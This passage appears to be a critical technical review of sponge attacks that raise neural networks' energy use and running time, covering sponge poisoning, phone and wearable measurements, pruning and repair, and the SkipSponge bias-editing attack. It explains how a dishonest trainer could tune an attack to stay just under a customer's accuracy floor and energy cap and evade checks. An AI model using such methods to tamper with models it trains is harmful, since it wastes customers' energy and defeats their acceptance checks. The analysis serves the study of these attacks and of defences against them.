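The table gives accuracy followed by energy ratio, with 5% of updates altered. The larger λ was 2.5 for CIFAR10 and CelebA, 5 for ResNet18 on GTSRB, and 10 for VGG16 on GTSRB.

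| Data and network | Honest | λ = 1 | Larger λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 92.3%, 0.749 | 91.4%, 0.847 | 90.6%, 0.915 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 88.0%, 0.689 | 89.9%, 0.821 | 87.6%, 0.889 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 94.7%, 0.767 | 94.7%, 0.861 | 94.0%, 0.955 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3%, 0.708 | 92.8%, 0.821 | 90.9%, 0.948 |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 76.2%, 0.673 | 79.3%, 0.956 | 78.7%, 0.975 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1%, 0.627 | 80.2%, 0.965 | 79.6%, 0.978 |

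With λ = 1, the poisoned models used 12% to 54% more energy than the unpoisoned ones, and none lost more than 0.9 points of accuracy. The larger values of λ raised the extra energy to between 22% and 56% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 points.

The attack did the most damage on CelebA, where VGG16 lost 94% of its energy saving from zero-skipping. Cinà and colleagues had expected it to be harder to raise energy use while keeping accuracy high on GTSRB and CelebA, because both datasets have many more images in some categories than in others. They suggest that the larger size of the CelebA images may have helped the attack.

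"Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning" concludes that large networks are especially vulnerable, because VGG16's energy use rose by a bigger percentage than ResNet18's on every dataset. However, the VGG16 models trained without the attack had lower energy ratios, so the attack had a larger saving to remove. At λ = 1, it removed about 40% of the available saving for both networks on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, and about 90% for both on CelebA. Two networks are also too few to establish an effect of size.

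Altering more updates made little difference. At λ = 1, five of the six models used slightly less energy with 15% of updates altered than with 5%. This is likely because the ordinary loss does not depend on how many neurons are active, so unaltered updates do little to undo the altered ones. The result matters more for federated learning, where an attacker may control only a few updates, than for outsourced training.

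On CelebA, the poisoned models were about three percentage points more accurate than the honest ones. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that the energy term makes a network use more of its capacity, while weight decay, a standard technique, keeps the weights small. The honest models may also not have been trained as well as they could have been. The researchers searched for good values of λ and σ for the attack but did no comparable search for the honest models. Either way, a minimum accuracy requirement based on the honest models would not have stopped any of the CelebA attacks.

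Each entry in the table is a single figure with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs, so small differences may not be meaningful. For example, VGG16 on GTSRB with λ = 10 reached 90.9% accuracy with 5% of updates altered but 93.2% with 15%. More tampering should not improve accuracy by 2.3 points, so some of that gap is probably chance.

All the energy figures come from a simulator of a zero-skipping chip, written for the earlier research on sponge examples, and the results include no measured running times. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) later tested the same training method on real devices, and *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) used a similar objective on models that process sensor data. In *The SkipSponge attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) instead changed the parameters of a trained model directly.

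### A floor and a cap

Suppose a customer orders a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR10 with an accuracy of at least 91% and an energy ratio of at most 0.85. A real contract would more likely cap the joules per picture, but the two limits are interchangeable for a given chip and architecture because the energy used without skipping is fixed.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy ratio | Floor of 91% | Cap of 0.85 |
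|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92.3% | 0.749 | Passes | Passes |
| λ = 1 | 91.4% | 0.847 | Passes | Passes |
| λ = 2.5 | 90.6% | 0.915 | Fails | Fails |

The model trained with λ = 1 uses 13.1% more energy than the honest one. The cap allows at most 13.5% more (0.85/0.749 = 1.135), so the attacker uses nearly all of the allowed increase. If classifying pictures were the only drain on a battery, a charge that lasts ten hours with the honest model would last about 8 hours 50 minutes with this one. The model meets both terms of the contract, so the customer would have no grounds to reject it.

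The model trained with λ = 2.5 wastes more energy, 22% above an honest model's use, but fails both the accuracy and energy checks. It would pass if the customer required only 90% accuracy and set no energy cap.

If the customer lowers the cap to 0.76, the honest model still passes by 0.011, but both poisoned models fail. No attack that meets this cap can raise energy use by more than 1.5%. A trainer could try a much smaller λ to get that 1.5%, but the gain would hardly justify the risk of exposure.

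Raising the accuracy floor can also limit the attack. With a floor of 92%, the honest model passes and both poisoned models fail, even without an energy cap. This works only where the attack lowers accuracy. On CelebA, the poisoned models would pass any floor that the honest models pass, so the customer would have to rely on the energy cap alone.

A floor close to the honest accuracy also creates a practical problem, because the customer estimates accuracy from a limited number of pictures. If the λ = 1 model's true accuracy is exactly 91.4%, it would score below 91% on about a third of random validation sets of 1,000 pictures, and on about 8% of sets of 10,000. A trainer who pushes the attack up to the limit therefore risks rejection and would probably leave a margin, which weakens the attack. But the honest model would also fail the 91% floor on about 6% of validation sets of 1,000 pictures,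 so the customer cannot raise the floor much without rejecting honest models more often.

### Can the customer set a tight cap?

The example assumes that the customer knows the honest ratio is 0.749. Cinà and colleagues argue that a customer could not know this in advance because the ratio varies widely with the network and the data. In their honest models, it ranged from 0.627 to 0.767.

The range shows that a loose cap protects some customers much less than others. The next table gives the most extra energy an attacker could add under two caps.

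| Data and network | Honest ratio | Room under a cap of 0.85 | Room under a cap of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.749 | 13.5% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 23.4% | 11.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 0.767 | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.708 | 20.1% | 8.8% |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 0.673 | 26.3% | 14.4% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.627 | 35.6% | 22.8% |

The same figures also weaken the argument. Cinà and colleagues report 24 models poisoned with the smooth count, and the lowest energy ratio among them is 0.811. A single cap of 0.77 would have accepted all six honest models and rejected all 24 poisoned ones, so a customer would not have needed a separate estimate for each network and dataset.

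That cap was set in hindsight, and none of the 24 attacks was tuned to meet it. A trainer who knew about the cap would lower λ to stay just under it. For VGG16 on CelebA, that would still allow an increase of up to 22.8%, compared with the largest reported increase of 57%.

A customer could narrow the estimate by using the architecture they specified, because honest ratios vary less within one network. They range from 0.673 to 0.767 for ResNet18 and from 0.627 to 0.708 for VGG16. A customer who orders VGG16 for CelebA and knows only the honest ratios for the other two datasets could set the cap at the higher of them, 0.708. This is much tighter than 0.85, but it would still let an attacker raise the ratio 12.9% above its honest value.

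The same rule would reject honest models for GTSRB. A customer who orders ResNet18 for traffic signs and knows the ratios for CIFAR10 and CelebA would set the cap at 0.749, but the honest model's ratio is 0.767. The rule would also reject the honest VGG16 model. To avoid this, the customer has to add a margin, which an attacker can use.

At least on this evidence, the argument holds for a truly tight cap, but a customer can do considerably better than guess. Another option is to train a small honest model on part of the data and measure its activity. Cinà and colleagues did not test whether such a model would predict the full model's energy ratio. They also do not report how much the ratio varies between honest runs, which a customer would need to know to set a fair margin.

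### How far the evidence for adaptivity goes

The evidence that a trainer can tune the attack to a customer's limits comes from experiments in which Cinà and colleagues varied λ and recorded the energy ratio and accuracy. Higher values generally produced models that used more energy, and accuracy fell when λ became too large. In the preprint, they did not set a cap for a customer and search for a model that met it. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they report that the attack is effective and that repair takes substantial resources, but they mention no test against a cap or a detector.

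The claim is still plausible. The energy ratio is at its honest level at λ = 0 and well above it at λ = 1. If the ratio changes fairly smoothly between them, then for any cap in that range, some value of λ will bring the ratio close to it. In the worked example, even the published settings happen to fit one reasonable pair of limits.

A proper trial would answer practical questions such as how many attempts the trainer needs. Each new value of λ takes another 100 passes through the data in these experiments. The customer pays for one run, so a long search would reduce whatever the attacker hopes to gain.

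The attack's success also depends on how accurately the trainer can predict the customer's measurement. The trainer may rely on a simulator, while the customer measures a real chip processing the customer's own pictures. In the worked example, the poisoned model stays under the cap by only 0.003, so a half-percent error in the trainer's estimate would be enough to make it fail.

High values of λ also made the validation loss unstable from one pass to the next, which makes the outcome harder to predict. This matters less to a trainer under a tight cap, who has to use a low λ anyway.

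The experiments don't show how a defence-aware version would perform. Poisoned models are easy to tell from honest ones when both are available. In the first ReLU layer of ResNet18 on CIFAR10, about 50% of activations were non-zero in the honest model and about 90% in the poisoned one. In VGG16, the share reached 100% in some ReLU layers. But without an honest model to compare against, a customer has to judge from experience whether 90% is unusual.

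An attacker who stays under a tight energy cap would leave fainter traces than these, because energy use and the number of active neurons rise together. Lowering the cap in the contract therefore reduces the evidence of an attack, but it also reduces the damage, so the cap partly substitutes for a detector.

### Repair by reversed training

A customer who suspects sponge poisoning could try to undo it. Cinà and colleagues reversed the sign of the energy term, so that training rewards inactive neurons:

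minimise over θ: (sum of L over all training examples) + λ·(sum of E over the chosen examples)

They started from the poisoned models with the highest energy use, those with the larger λ and 15% of updates altered, and trained each for another 100 passes through the data. They again had to choose λ and σ carefully, because giving energy too much weight left so many neurons inactive that the models used very little energy but were useless.

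The table gives accuracy and energy ratio at each stage.

| Data and network | Honest | Poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 92.3%, 0.749 | 90.9%, 0.922 | 90.4%, 0.770 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 88.0%, 0.689 | 87.9%, 0.894 | 85.5%, 0.713 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 94.7%, 0.767 | 92.9%, 0.967 | 92.7%, 0.858 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3%, 0.708 | 93.2%, 0.956 | 90.3%, 0.912 |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 76.2%, 0.673 | 78.1%, 0.978 | 78.0%, 0.564 |
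| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1%, 0.627 | 79.7%, 0.984 | 78.7%, 0.555 |

Cinà and colleagues conclude that long retraining can restore a poisoned model. Their figures fully support this only for CelebA, where the retrained models used 11% to 16% less energy than the honestly trained ones and were more accurate. On CIFAR10, retraining removed 88% of the excess energy use, but VGG16 lost another 2.4 points of accuracy. On GTSRB, it removed 55% of the excess for ResNet18 and only 18% for VGG16, which also lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

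The customer in the worked example wants at least 91% accuracy and a ratio of at most 0.85. The repaired ResNet18 model would meet the ratio limit but not the accuracy requirement, because its accuracy is 90.4%, slightly below that of the poisoned model it came from.

The CelebA results show that honest training can produce different energy levels. ResNet18 had an energy ratio of 0.673 after ordinary training, but 0.564 when trained to save energy, with no loss of accuracy. A customer could require energy-saving training in the contract and set a lower cap. That cap would be harder to estimate in advance, because an honest model trained in the ordinary way would be a poor guide.

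The customer can tell whether the repair has worked just by measuring the model's energy use on ordinary inputs. Verifying a repair is harder with a backdoor.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the repair took as many passes through the data as the original training. When Cinà and colleagues stopped it early, the model used more energy or was less accurate than an honestly trained one. They conclude that a customer would do better to throw the model away, and in the abstract of the published version they describe repair as "prohibitive" for most users.

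This is hardest on customers who outsourced because they lacked computing power. Those who lacked expertise might be able to rent the machines, but they would still have to choose λ and σ or pay someone else to do it, and a second hired trainer would need checking too. A customer with both the computing power and the skill could use the same 100 passes to train a new model from scratch. That would take no more computation than the repair and would also produce the clean reference model that the customer lacked when setting the cap.

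## Sponge poisoning on phones and wearable sensors

Cinà and colleagues calculated their energy ratios with a simulated chip. Two later studies applied the same training method to small models meant for battery-powered devices and measured energy on physical hardware. These measurements are much weaker evidence for the threat than the simulations. Energy is hard to measure on consumer devices, and much hardware never skips zeros.

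### Two phones

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, by Wang and colleagues (2023), tested sponge poisoning on two phones. One had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Qualcomm's newest phone processor at the time. The other had the older Snapdragon 845, from the first generation of phone chips with hardware acceleration for neural networks. The models were MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, compact networks designed for phones. They were trained on CIFAR10, and the attack altered 25% of the updates. In the simulator, the attack raised MobileNetV2's energy ratio to about 0.94 at λ = 10 and about 0.98 at higher values of λ.

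An app then ran each model on test pictures for 25 to 40 minutes. Before each run, the researchers fully charged the phone, switched it to flight mode, closed other programs and dimmed the screen. They recorded how far the battery level fell and sampled the battery's current and voltage, which together give the power. Multiplying their power figures by the running time gives the energy in the last column.

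| Phone and network | Model | Battery used | Power | Running time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | Honest | 16% | 6.32 W | 2,229 s | 14.1 kJ |
| | λ = 1 | 17% | 6.98 W | 2,027 s | 14.1 kJ |
| | λ = 10 | 20% | 6.98 W | 1,933 s | 13.5 kJ |
| | λ = 20 | 21% | 7.08 W | 2,033 s | 14.4 kJ |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | Honest | 16% | 6.99 W | 1,620 s | 11.3 kJ |
| | λ = 10 | 20% | 6.89 W | 1,626 s | 11.2 kJ |
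| 845, MobileNetV3 | Honest | 16% | 3.40 W | 1,442 s | 4.9 kJ |
| | λ = 1 | 18% | 3.43 W | 1,438 s | 4.9 kJ |
| | λ = 10 | 19% | 3.44 W | 1,438 s | 4.9 kJ |
| | λ = 20 | 18% | 3.45 W | 1,416 s | 4.9 kJ |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | Honest | 14% | 3.39 W | 1,157 s | 3.9 kJ |
| | λ = 10 | 16% | 3.28 W | 1,208 s | 4.0 kJ |

The battery column covers the whole run, but the power and time columns leave out the first ten passes through the pictures. The researchers recorded those passes separately because the newer phone heats up and then slows down.

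Judged by battery level, the attack worked on the newer phone, where the most strongly poisoned model used 31% more charge than the honest model. On the older phone, poisoning increased the battery drop by only two or three percentage points, and Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from that increase.

Poisoning had almost no effect on the electrical readings from either phone. With λ = 20, MobileNetV3 drew 12% more power on the newer phone but finished 9% sooner, so its energy use rose by only 2%. With λ = 10, its energy use fell by 4%. MobileNetV2 used four more percentage points of battery charge on that phone, even though its measured energy use fell slightly. Poisoning didn't consistently slow the models either. Every poisoned MobileNetV3 finished sooner than the honest one, while the poisoned MobileNetV2 models took 0.4% and 4% longer.

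The two kinds of measurement cannot both be right. The phone shows its battery level in whole points, so rounding could account for a difference of one point but not five. The measurements also differ for the honest model, MobileNetV3. Its current readings over the whole run on the newer phone add up to about 1,040 milliampere-hours, or 23% of the battery's stated capacity, but the table gives 16%. The researchers could not measure this more directly because Google had closed several low-level Android interfaces to outside developers in 2018. They also give only one figure per model, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs.

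They cite the phone's hourly discharge rate as further evidence. Its median on the newer phone rose from 36% to 45% per hour for both networks. But this rate measures power, and a model that processes pictures faster can drain the battery faster without using more energy per picture.

### Why the chip matters

Wang and colleagues suggest that newer phones may be more vulnerable because they have better accelerators. The reasoning is sound in principle, but two phones are too few to test it, and the two differ in many ways besides their accelerators.

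The paper's example of a phone chip that skips zeros is Samsung's Exynos 9820. Its accelerator performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with no zero weights, and 11.5 trillion when three quarters of the weights are zero. Neither test phone has this chip. The efficiency gain in this example also comes from zero weights, whereas sponge poisoning removes zero activations.

Most other processors save less by skipping zeros. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020), Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan studied an attack that alters the input so that fewer activations are zero. On a general-purpose processor adapted to exploit zeros, the attack raised running time by 4% to 14%, less than on a specialised accelerator. They explain that a general-purpose processor uses part of its running time for loop counters and similar bookkeeping, so it gains less from zeros. Gu and colleagues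 note in their 2026 survey of latency attacks that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros.

A rough calculation for the ResNet18 that Cinà and colleagues poisoned on CIFAR10 with λ = 2.5 shows that the threat shrinks quickly if a real chip achieves only part of the saving that their simulated chip does.

| Share of the simulated saving | Honest ratio | Poisoned ratio | Extra energy |
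|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.749 | 0.915 | 22% |
| Half | 0.875 | 0.958 | 9.5% |
| A tenth | 0.975 | 0.992 | 1.7% |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The disappointing phone measurements would make sense if the app's code skipped few zeros, but the experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from measurement error.

### Models for wearable sensors

In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) attacked models that recognise what a person is doing from motion-sensor readings. They used two public datasets, UCI HAR and MotionSense, recorded with smartphone accelerometers and gyroscopes. In their scenario, the customer outsources the training and the trainer adds the sponge term to the training objective. They set λ to 1 and altered none, 10% or all of the updates.

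Energy use and running time both rose with the share of altered updates. Accuracy dropped significantly when the trainer altered 10% of the updates but recovered when the trainer altered more, so a customer with a strict accuracy requirement might have rejected a model from the milder attack and accepted one from the stronger attack. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the energy term acts as a regulariser, which discourages the model from memorising its training examples.

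The energy figures are weak evidence about wearables because the researchers measured them on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They used CodeCarbon, a program that estimates the energy that code consumes, and some readings were zero because the models used too little energy to register. They describe the differences in energy use as marginal, and the honestly trained model's baseline varied from run to run.

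In their survey, Gu and colleagues summarise the attack's effect as a roughly fourfold energy overhead. Sponge poisoning could quadruple a model's energy use only if skipping zeros had been saving at least three quarters of the energy the model would otherwise use, and an ordinary graphics card saves little or nothing that way. The ratio is also unreliable if the baseline reading is near the lower limit of what the program can measure. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may just reflect a tiny baseline, which seems the more likely explanation here.

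### Pruning as a defence

Developers often prune a model, removing the parts that contribute least, before putting it on a small device. Hasan and colleagues tested whether pruning also counters sponge poisoning by removing 10% to 50% of either the individual weights or whole neurons. The defence suits outsourced training because the customer can apply it to the delivered model without the trainer's cooperation.

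Removing 10% of the neurons cut energy use and running time significantly and left accuracy about the same. Heavier pruning saved more but made the models less accurate, especially when it removed neurons rather than weights. Weight pruning also reduced running time more. The survey reports that pruning reduced energy use from four times the normal level to about 1.3 times, which would still leave a 30% excess if the figures were reliable.

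Pruning also made the honest models more efficient, so part of the improvement does not come from undoing the attack. For example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs might have 500 that are non-zero in the honest model and 900 in the poisoned one. If the customer removes 30% of the weights at random, a chip that skips both zero weights and zero activations does 350 multiplications for the honest model and 630 for the poisoned one. Both numbers have fallen by 30%, but the poisoned model still does 80% more multiplications. Pruning narrows that gap only if it mainly removes connections from the neurons that the attack activated. On a chip that skips zero activations but not zero weights, removing scattered weights would not reduce the number of multiplications.

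A customer therefore has to compare the pruned model with an honest model pruned in the same way, and again lacks that reference. The loss of accuracy is easier to check. In the earlier example of a ResNet18 with 91.4% accuracy and a required 91%, the customer could prune only until the model had lost 0.4 points. It is also unclear how well pruning would work against a trainer who expects it, since Gu and colleagues found no test of it against an adaptive attacker.

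### When extra cost becomes a failure

Even a real increase in a model's energy use or running time may do no practical harm. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a simple formula for delays. Suppose a system normally takes time T to respond, the model accounts for a share f of that time, and an attack multiplies the model's running time by A. If the steps run one after another and the rest stay the same, the whole response takes

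T · (1 + f·(A − 1))

The system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

The slack is the spare time between T and D. A wearable might take 20 milliseconds (T) to process each batch of sensor readings, 12 of them in the model, with a new batch arriving every 22 milliseconds (D). Then f is 0.6 and D/T is 1.1, so the attack has to slow the model by more than about 17% to make the device fall behind. If running time rose by the same percentage as energy use, the ResNet18 poisoned with λ = 1 would slow down by 13% and the device would keep up. The version with λ = 2.5 would slow down by 22%, and the device would fall behind because each batch would take 22.7 milliseconds.

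If the device queues its readings, that small overrun accumulates, and the device is a second behind after about half a minute. If it discards late batches instead, it stays up to date but loses data.

More time between batches would rule out the failure. An honestly trained ResNet18 with an energy ratio of 0.749 can be made to use at most 34% more energy, which would bring the response to 24 milliseconds. With 25 milliseconds between batches, no sponge attack on this model could make the device late under the same assumption.

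The survey's most striking example of dilution is SlowTrack, a different kind of attack that feeds altered camera images to a driving system. It slowed object tracking by an average of 454-fold but the whole camera pipeline by only 28-fold, because tracking normally takes up a small part of the pipeline's running time.

The effect on battery life also depends on the model's share of the device's power use. If the model accounts for 30% of that use, a 13% increase in the model's energy shortens a ten-hour charge to about 9 hours 37 minutes. People who charge a watch every night may not notice, but a medical sensor that has to last a ten-hour shift would run out of power before the shift ended.

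### Measuring on the target device

A customer who knows which device will run the model can measure the model's energy use on that device before accepting it. This test exposes any sponge attack that pushes energy use there over the agreed cap, however the trainer carried it out. It also lets the customer disregard increases that appear in simulation but not on the real chip.

The test cannot detect attacks tuned to stay below the cap, or attacks that waste energy only on inputs the customer has not tried. Its result also applies only to the hardware and software tested. For example, a model that looks harmless on the customer's current phone could waste energy if the customer later moves it to a chip that skips zeros.

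The phone experiment's battery readings were also coarse. One point of battery level equalled about 6% of the honest model's consumption, so rounding could conceal a moderate attack. Running the model until the battery has lost 80 points would reduce that error to about 1%, and an external power meter would avoid it.

Even if the customer measures the model's energy use exactly, at say 14.4 kilojoules, they cannot tell whether that is normal without a clean reference model. A different network is a poor substitute because clean networks also differ in energy use. On the newer phone, the clean MobileNetV2 used 20% less energy than the clean MobileNetV3. Repeating the measurement does not help either, since it only makes the suspect model's figure more precise.

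The customer can find out whether the device is vulnerable, without training a model. They could run the ordered architecture on it twice, once with artificial weights that keep nearly all neurons active and once with weights that keep most of them at zero. If both versions use about the same energy, the device does not save energy on zeros, so sponge poisoning can do little harm. If they differ, the version with active neurons uses roughly as much energy as any model of this design could.

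Counting the delivered model's non-zero activations would complement the energy reading, because the count does not depend on temperature or battery age. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting such a measure of work alongside running times. But like the energy reading, the count means little without a clean reference model.

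## SkipSponge: raising energy use within a set accuracy loss

A trainer who uses sponge poisoning finds out only after training whether the model meets the customer's limits. SkipSponge, which te Lintelo and colleagues published in September 2025, starts from a trained model. The attacker changes some of its parameters in small steps and checks the accuracy after each step. On most image classifiers, SkipSponge raises energy use much less than sponge poisoning does. Its designers argue that it is much harder to notice, but their evidence only partly supports this.

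### How a bias affects energy use

Before a neuron applies ReLU, it adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sum. Raising the bias raises the sum for every input, so fewer sums fall below zero, ReLU outputs fewer zeros, and a zero-skipping chip skips fewer computations.

In many image classifiers, the bias belongs to batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values on their way to ReLU. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, worked out which values end up positive. Let z be a value rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. Batch normalisation passes γz + β to ReLU, where training has set γ and the bias β. If γ is positive, the neuron is active when

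z > −β/γ

If γ = 1, β = −1 and z follows a standard normal distribution, about 16% of the activations are non-zero. Raising β to −0.5 increases this share to 31%, and raising β to 0 increases it to 50%. This can reduce accuracy because later layers receive non-zero values where they used to receive zeros.

In a convolutional network, one bias applies at every position in the picture. For 32-by-32-pixel pictures, each bias in the first layer of VGG16 affects 1,024 activations, while each one in the last convolutional layers affects only four. This fits te Lintelo and colleagues' observation that most of the extra energy came from the first few layers.

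The attack needs a function such as ReLU that produces zeros. With LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, the unpoisoned models already used nearly the maximum energy.

### The threshold τ

The idea of editing a finished model comes from *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021), which shows how to plant backdoors by changing weights directly while limiting the loss of accuracy. SkipSponge changes biases instead, under a similar limit. The attacker raises a bias a little, then measures accuracy and simulated energy use. The attacker keeps the change only if the model's total loss of accuracy is no more than a threshold τ and its energy use has not fallen, and otherwise restores the previous value.

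If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the honest model, the finished model satisfies

accuracy(θ) ≥ accuracy(θ₀) − τ

A trainer who knows the customer's accuracy target a* can therefore set τ to accuracy(θ₀) − a*. For an honest model with 92% accuracy and a target of 91%, τ is one percentage point. This makes SkipSponge a more direct limit-adaptive attack than sponge poisoning. Each check requires running pictures through the model, without retraining it. A cautious trainer would choose a smaller τ to leave a margin.

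Te Lintelo and colleagues add that SkipSponge lets the attacker cap energy use, which they consider impossible with sponge poisoning. But a trainer can also aim for a cap by adjusting λ, so SkipSponge's advantage seems to be only convenience, since it can stop as soon as the measured energy reaches the cap. They report no test of such a cap.

In the SkipSponge experiments on VGG16, the researchers tried limits on accuracy loss of 0%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and higher limits allowed larger increases in energy use. Accuracy fell to the permitted minimum as soon as they altered the first layer. After that, the attack could keep only changes that didn't reduce accuracy further, which may explain why the deeper layers added so little to the energy increase.

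The attack needs few pictures. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, five training pictures were enough to raise energy use by 3.3%, with accuracy falling from 91% to 88%. With 500 pictures, energy use rose by 4.0% and accuracy fell to 89%. Needing so few pictures makes the attack easier for an outsider who tampers with a downloaded model, but hardly matters to a dishonest trainer, who already has the whole dataset.

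### Energy gained and accuracy lost

Te Lintelo and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet18 and VGG16, using the same kind of chip simulator as the earlier sponge research. They set τ to 5% for SkipSponge. For sponge poisoning, they used λ = 2.5 and altered 5% of the updates. The only new dataset, TinyImageNet, contains small photographs in 200 categories. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack, then the increase in energy use over the honest model.

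| Data and network | Honest accuracy | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 99% | 94%, +11.8% | 97%, +8.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 99% | 94%, +6.7% | 98%, +6.4% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 91% | 89%, +4.0% | 86%, +32.6% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 92% | 87%, +3.0% | 91%, +22.6% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 88% | 83%, +6.5% | 74%, +25.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 93% | 88%, +3.6% | 92%, +13.6% |
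| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 55% | 50%, +3.3% | 44%, +38.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 57% | 52%, +1.4% | 54%, +24.8% |

Sponge poisoning wasted several times as much energy as SkipSponge on every dataset except the simple MNIST digits. If a ResNet18 model trained on CIFAR10 were the only drain on a battery, a charge that lasts ten hours with the unattacked model would last about 9 hours 43 minutes after SkipSponge and 8 hours 9 minutes after sponge poisoning.

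SkipSponge also lost the full five points of accuracy it was allowed on seven of the eight classifiers. On MNIST, this raises the error rate from one digit in a hundred to six, which a customer with any experience of the task would probably reject. Sponge poisoning reduced accuracy less than SkipSponge on all four datasets for ResNet18, but more on three of the four for VGG16. Its 14-point drop for VGG16 on GTSRB is much larger than any Cinà and colleagues found, even with λ = 10. The honestly trained VGG16 was also less accurate here, at 88% compared with their 93.3%, so the two teams' training runs evidently differed in more than the attack.

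The comparison had a different result for models that produce pictures. The researchers tested StarGAN, which edits photographs of faces, CGAN, which draws digits, and two kinds of autoencoder, which compress a picture and rebuild it. These models have no accuracy in the usual sense, so they measured how similar each model's pictures were to those of the honest model, with 1 meaning identical.

| Model and task | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
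|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, changing age | 0.95, +4.8% | 0.84, +1.5% |
| StarGAN, black hair | 0.95, +5.3% | 0.84, +1.4% |
| CGAN, MNIST | 0.95, +4.9% | 0.49, +0.1% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 0.95, +13.1% | 0.93, +4.4% |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR10 | 0.95, +9.6% | 0.88, +7.1% |
| Variational autoencoder, MNIST | 0.95, +9.3% | 0.96, +3.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, CIFAR10 | 0.95, +8.7% | 0.93, +2.7% |

Across both tables, the increases range from 1.4% to 13.1% for SkipSponge and from 0.1% to 38.6% for sponge poisoning. The results differ between the two kinds of model, which these overall ranges don't show.

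Comparing the attacks at the same accuracy loss is fairer. Te Lintelo and colleagues did this for five models by setting τ to the loss sponge poisoning had caused. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, at 91% accuracy, SkipSponge raised energy use by 2.1% and sponge poisoning by 22.6%. For VGG16 on GTSRB, at 74%, the figures were 10.9% and 25.8%. The attacks did equally well on ResNet18 with MNIST, while SkipSponge still raised energy use much more than sponge poisoning on StarGAN and the autoencoder.

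The customer in the earlier example wants a ResNet18 for CIFAR10 with at least 91% accuracy and an energy ratio of at most 0.85. If the honest ratio is 0.749, as in the earlier experiments, a SkipSponge model with 91% accuracy has a ratio of about 0.765. It passes both checks, but so does the model sponge-poisoned with λ = 1, which uses 13.1% more energy than the honest model. A trainer who wants to do the most damage within these limits would therefore choose sponge poisoning. If the customer lowers the cap to 0.77, no attack that passes the check can add more than 2.8% to energy use, and SkipSponge comes close to that.

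An energy increase of 2% or 3% would be too small to show up in a phone's rounded battery reading. Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-skipping chips cited in the earlier sponge papers exist only as simulated designs. On a chip that achieved half of the simulated saving, the 3.0% increase would shrink to about 1.3%.

### Active neurons as a warning sign

The researchers' main argument that SkipSponge is stealthy is based on the share of positive activations in each layer of VGG16 on CIFAR10. Sponge poisoning raised this share by 10 to 50 percentage points in every layer, and to more than 99% in some. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and sometimes raised it by only a few points. They conclude that a customer could not easily detect SkipSponge by checking these shares, and report similar behaviour in their other models.

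Part of the difference comes from the strength of the attacks. The SkipSponge model used 4.0% more energy than the honest one, and the sponge-poisoned model used 32.6% more. A fair comparison of stealth would have required lowering λ until both models wasted the same amount of energy. The researchers did not do this, so a weaker version of sponge poisoning might be just as hard to see as SkipSponge.

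The fainter pattern can also come with lower accuracy, which every customer checks. SkipSponge lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR10 by five percentage points, while sponge poisoning lowered it by one. The paper's tables conflict on the VGG16 model in the activation comparison. One gives 89% accuracy after SkipSponge and 86% after sponge poisoning, and another reverses the figures.

The customer also needs a baseline for the activations. Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero activations after ReLU in seven honest networks and found averages from 40% to 62% on ordinary photographs. The share also depended on the pictures, as ResNet18 had 59% on ordinary photographs but 68% on the hundred that activated it most, which tended to show flat, evenly coloured surfaces. A customer who finds a share a few points higher than expected therefore cannot tell whether the cause is an attack,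 the network or the choice of pictures.

A share above 99%, however, looks odd even without a clean reference model, because it means the ReLU layer sets almost no values to zero. In this respect, SkipSponge has an advantage over strong sponge poisoning.

### Changes in the biases

A customer who knows about SkipSponge could inspect the biases directly. Te Lintelo and colleagues compared the average bias in each batch normalisation layer of the three VGG16 models. In every layer, the SkipSponge model was closer to the honest model than the sponge-poisoned one was.

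This result is nearly inevitable, because the attacker made the SkipSponge model by editing that same honest model, while sponge poisoning trained a new one from scratch. A second honest training run would also have produced different biases, but the comparison does not include one to show how large the normal difference is. A customer who outsourced the training could not make this comparison, because they do not have the original model.

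Averages can also hide a few large changes. If an attacker raises six of the 64 biases in a layer by 0.5, the layer's average rises by less than 0.05. Checking each bias might reveal more, but the researchers did not test this.

### The user study

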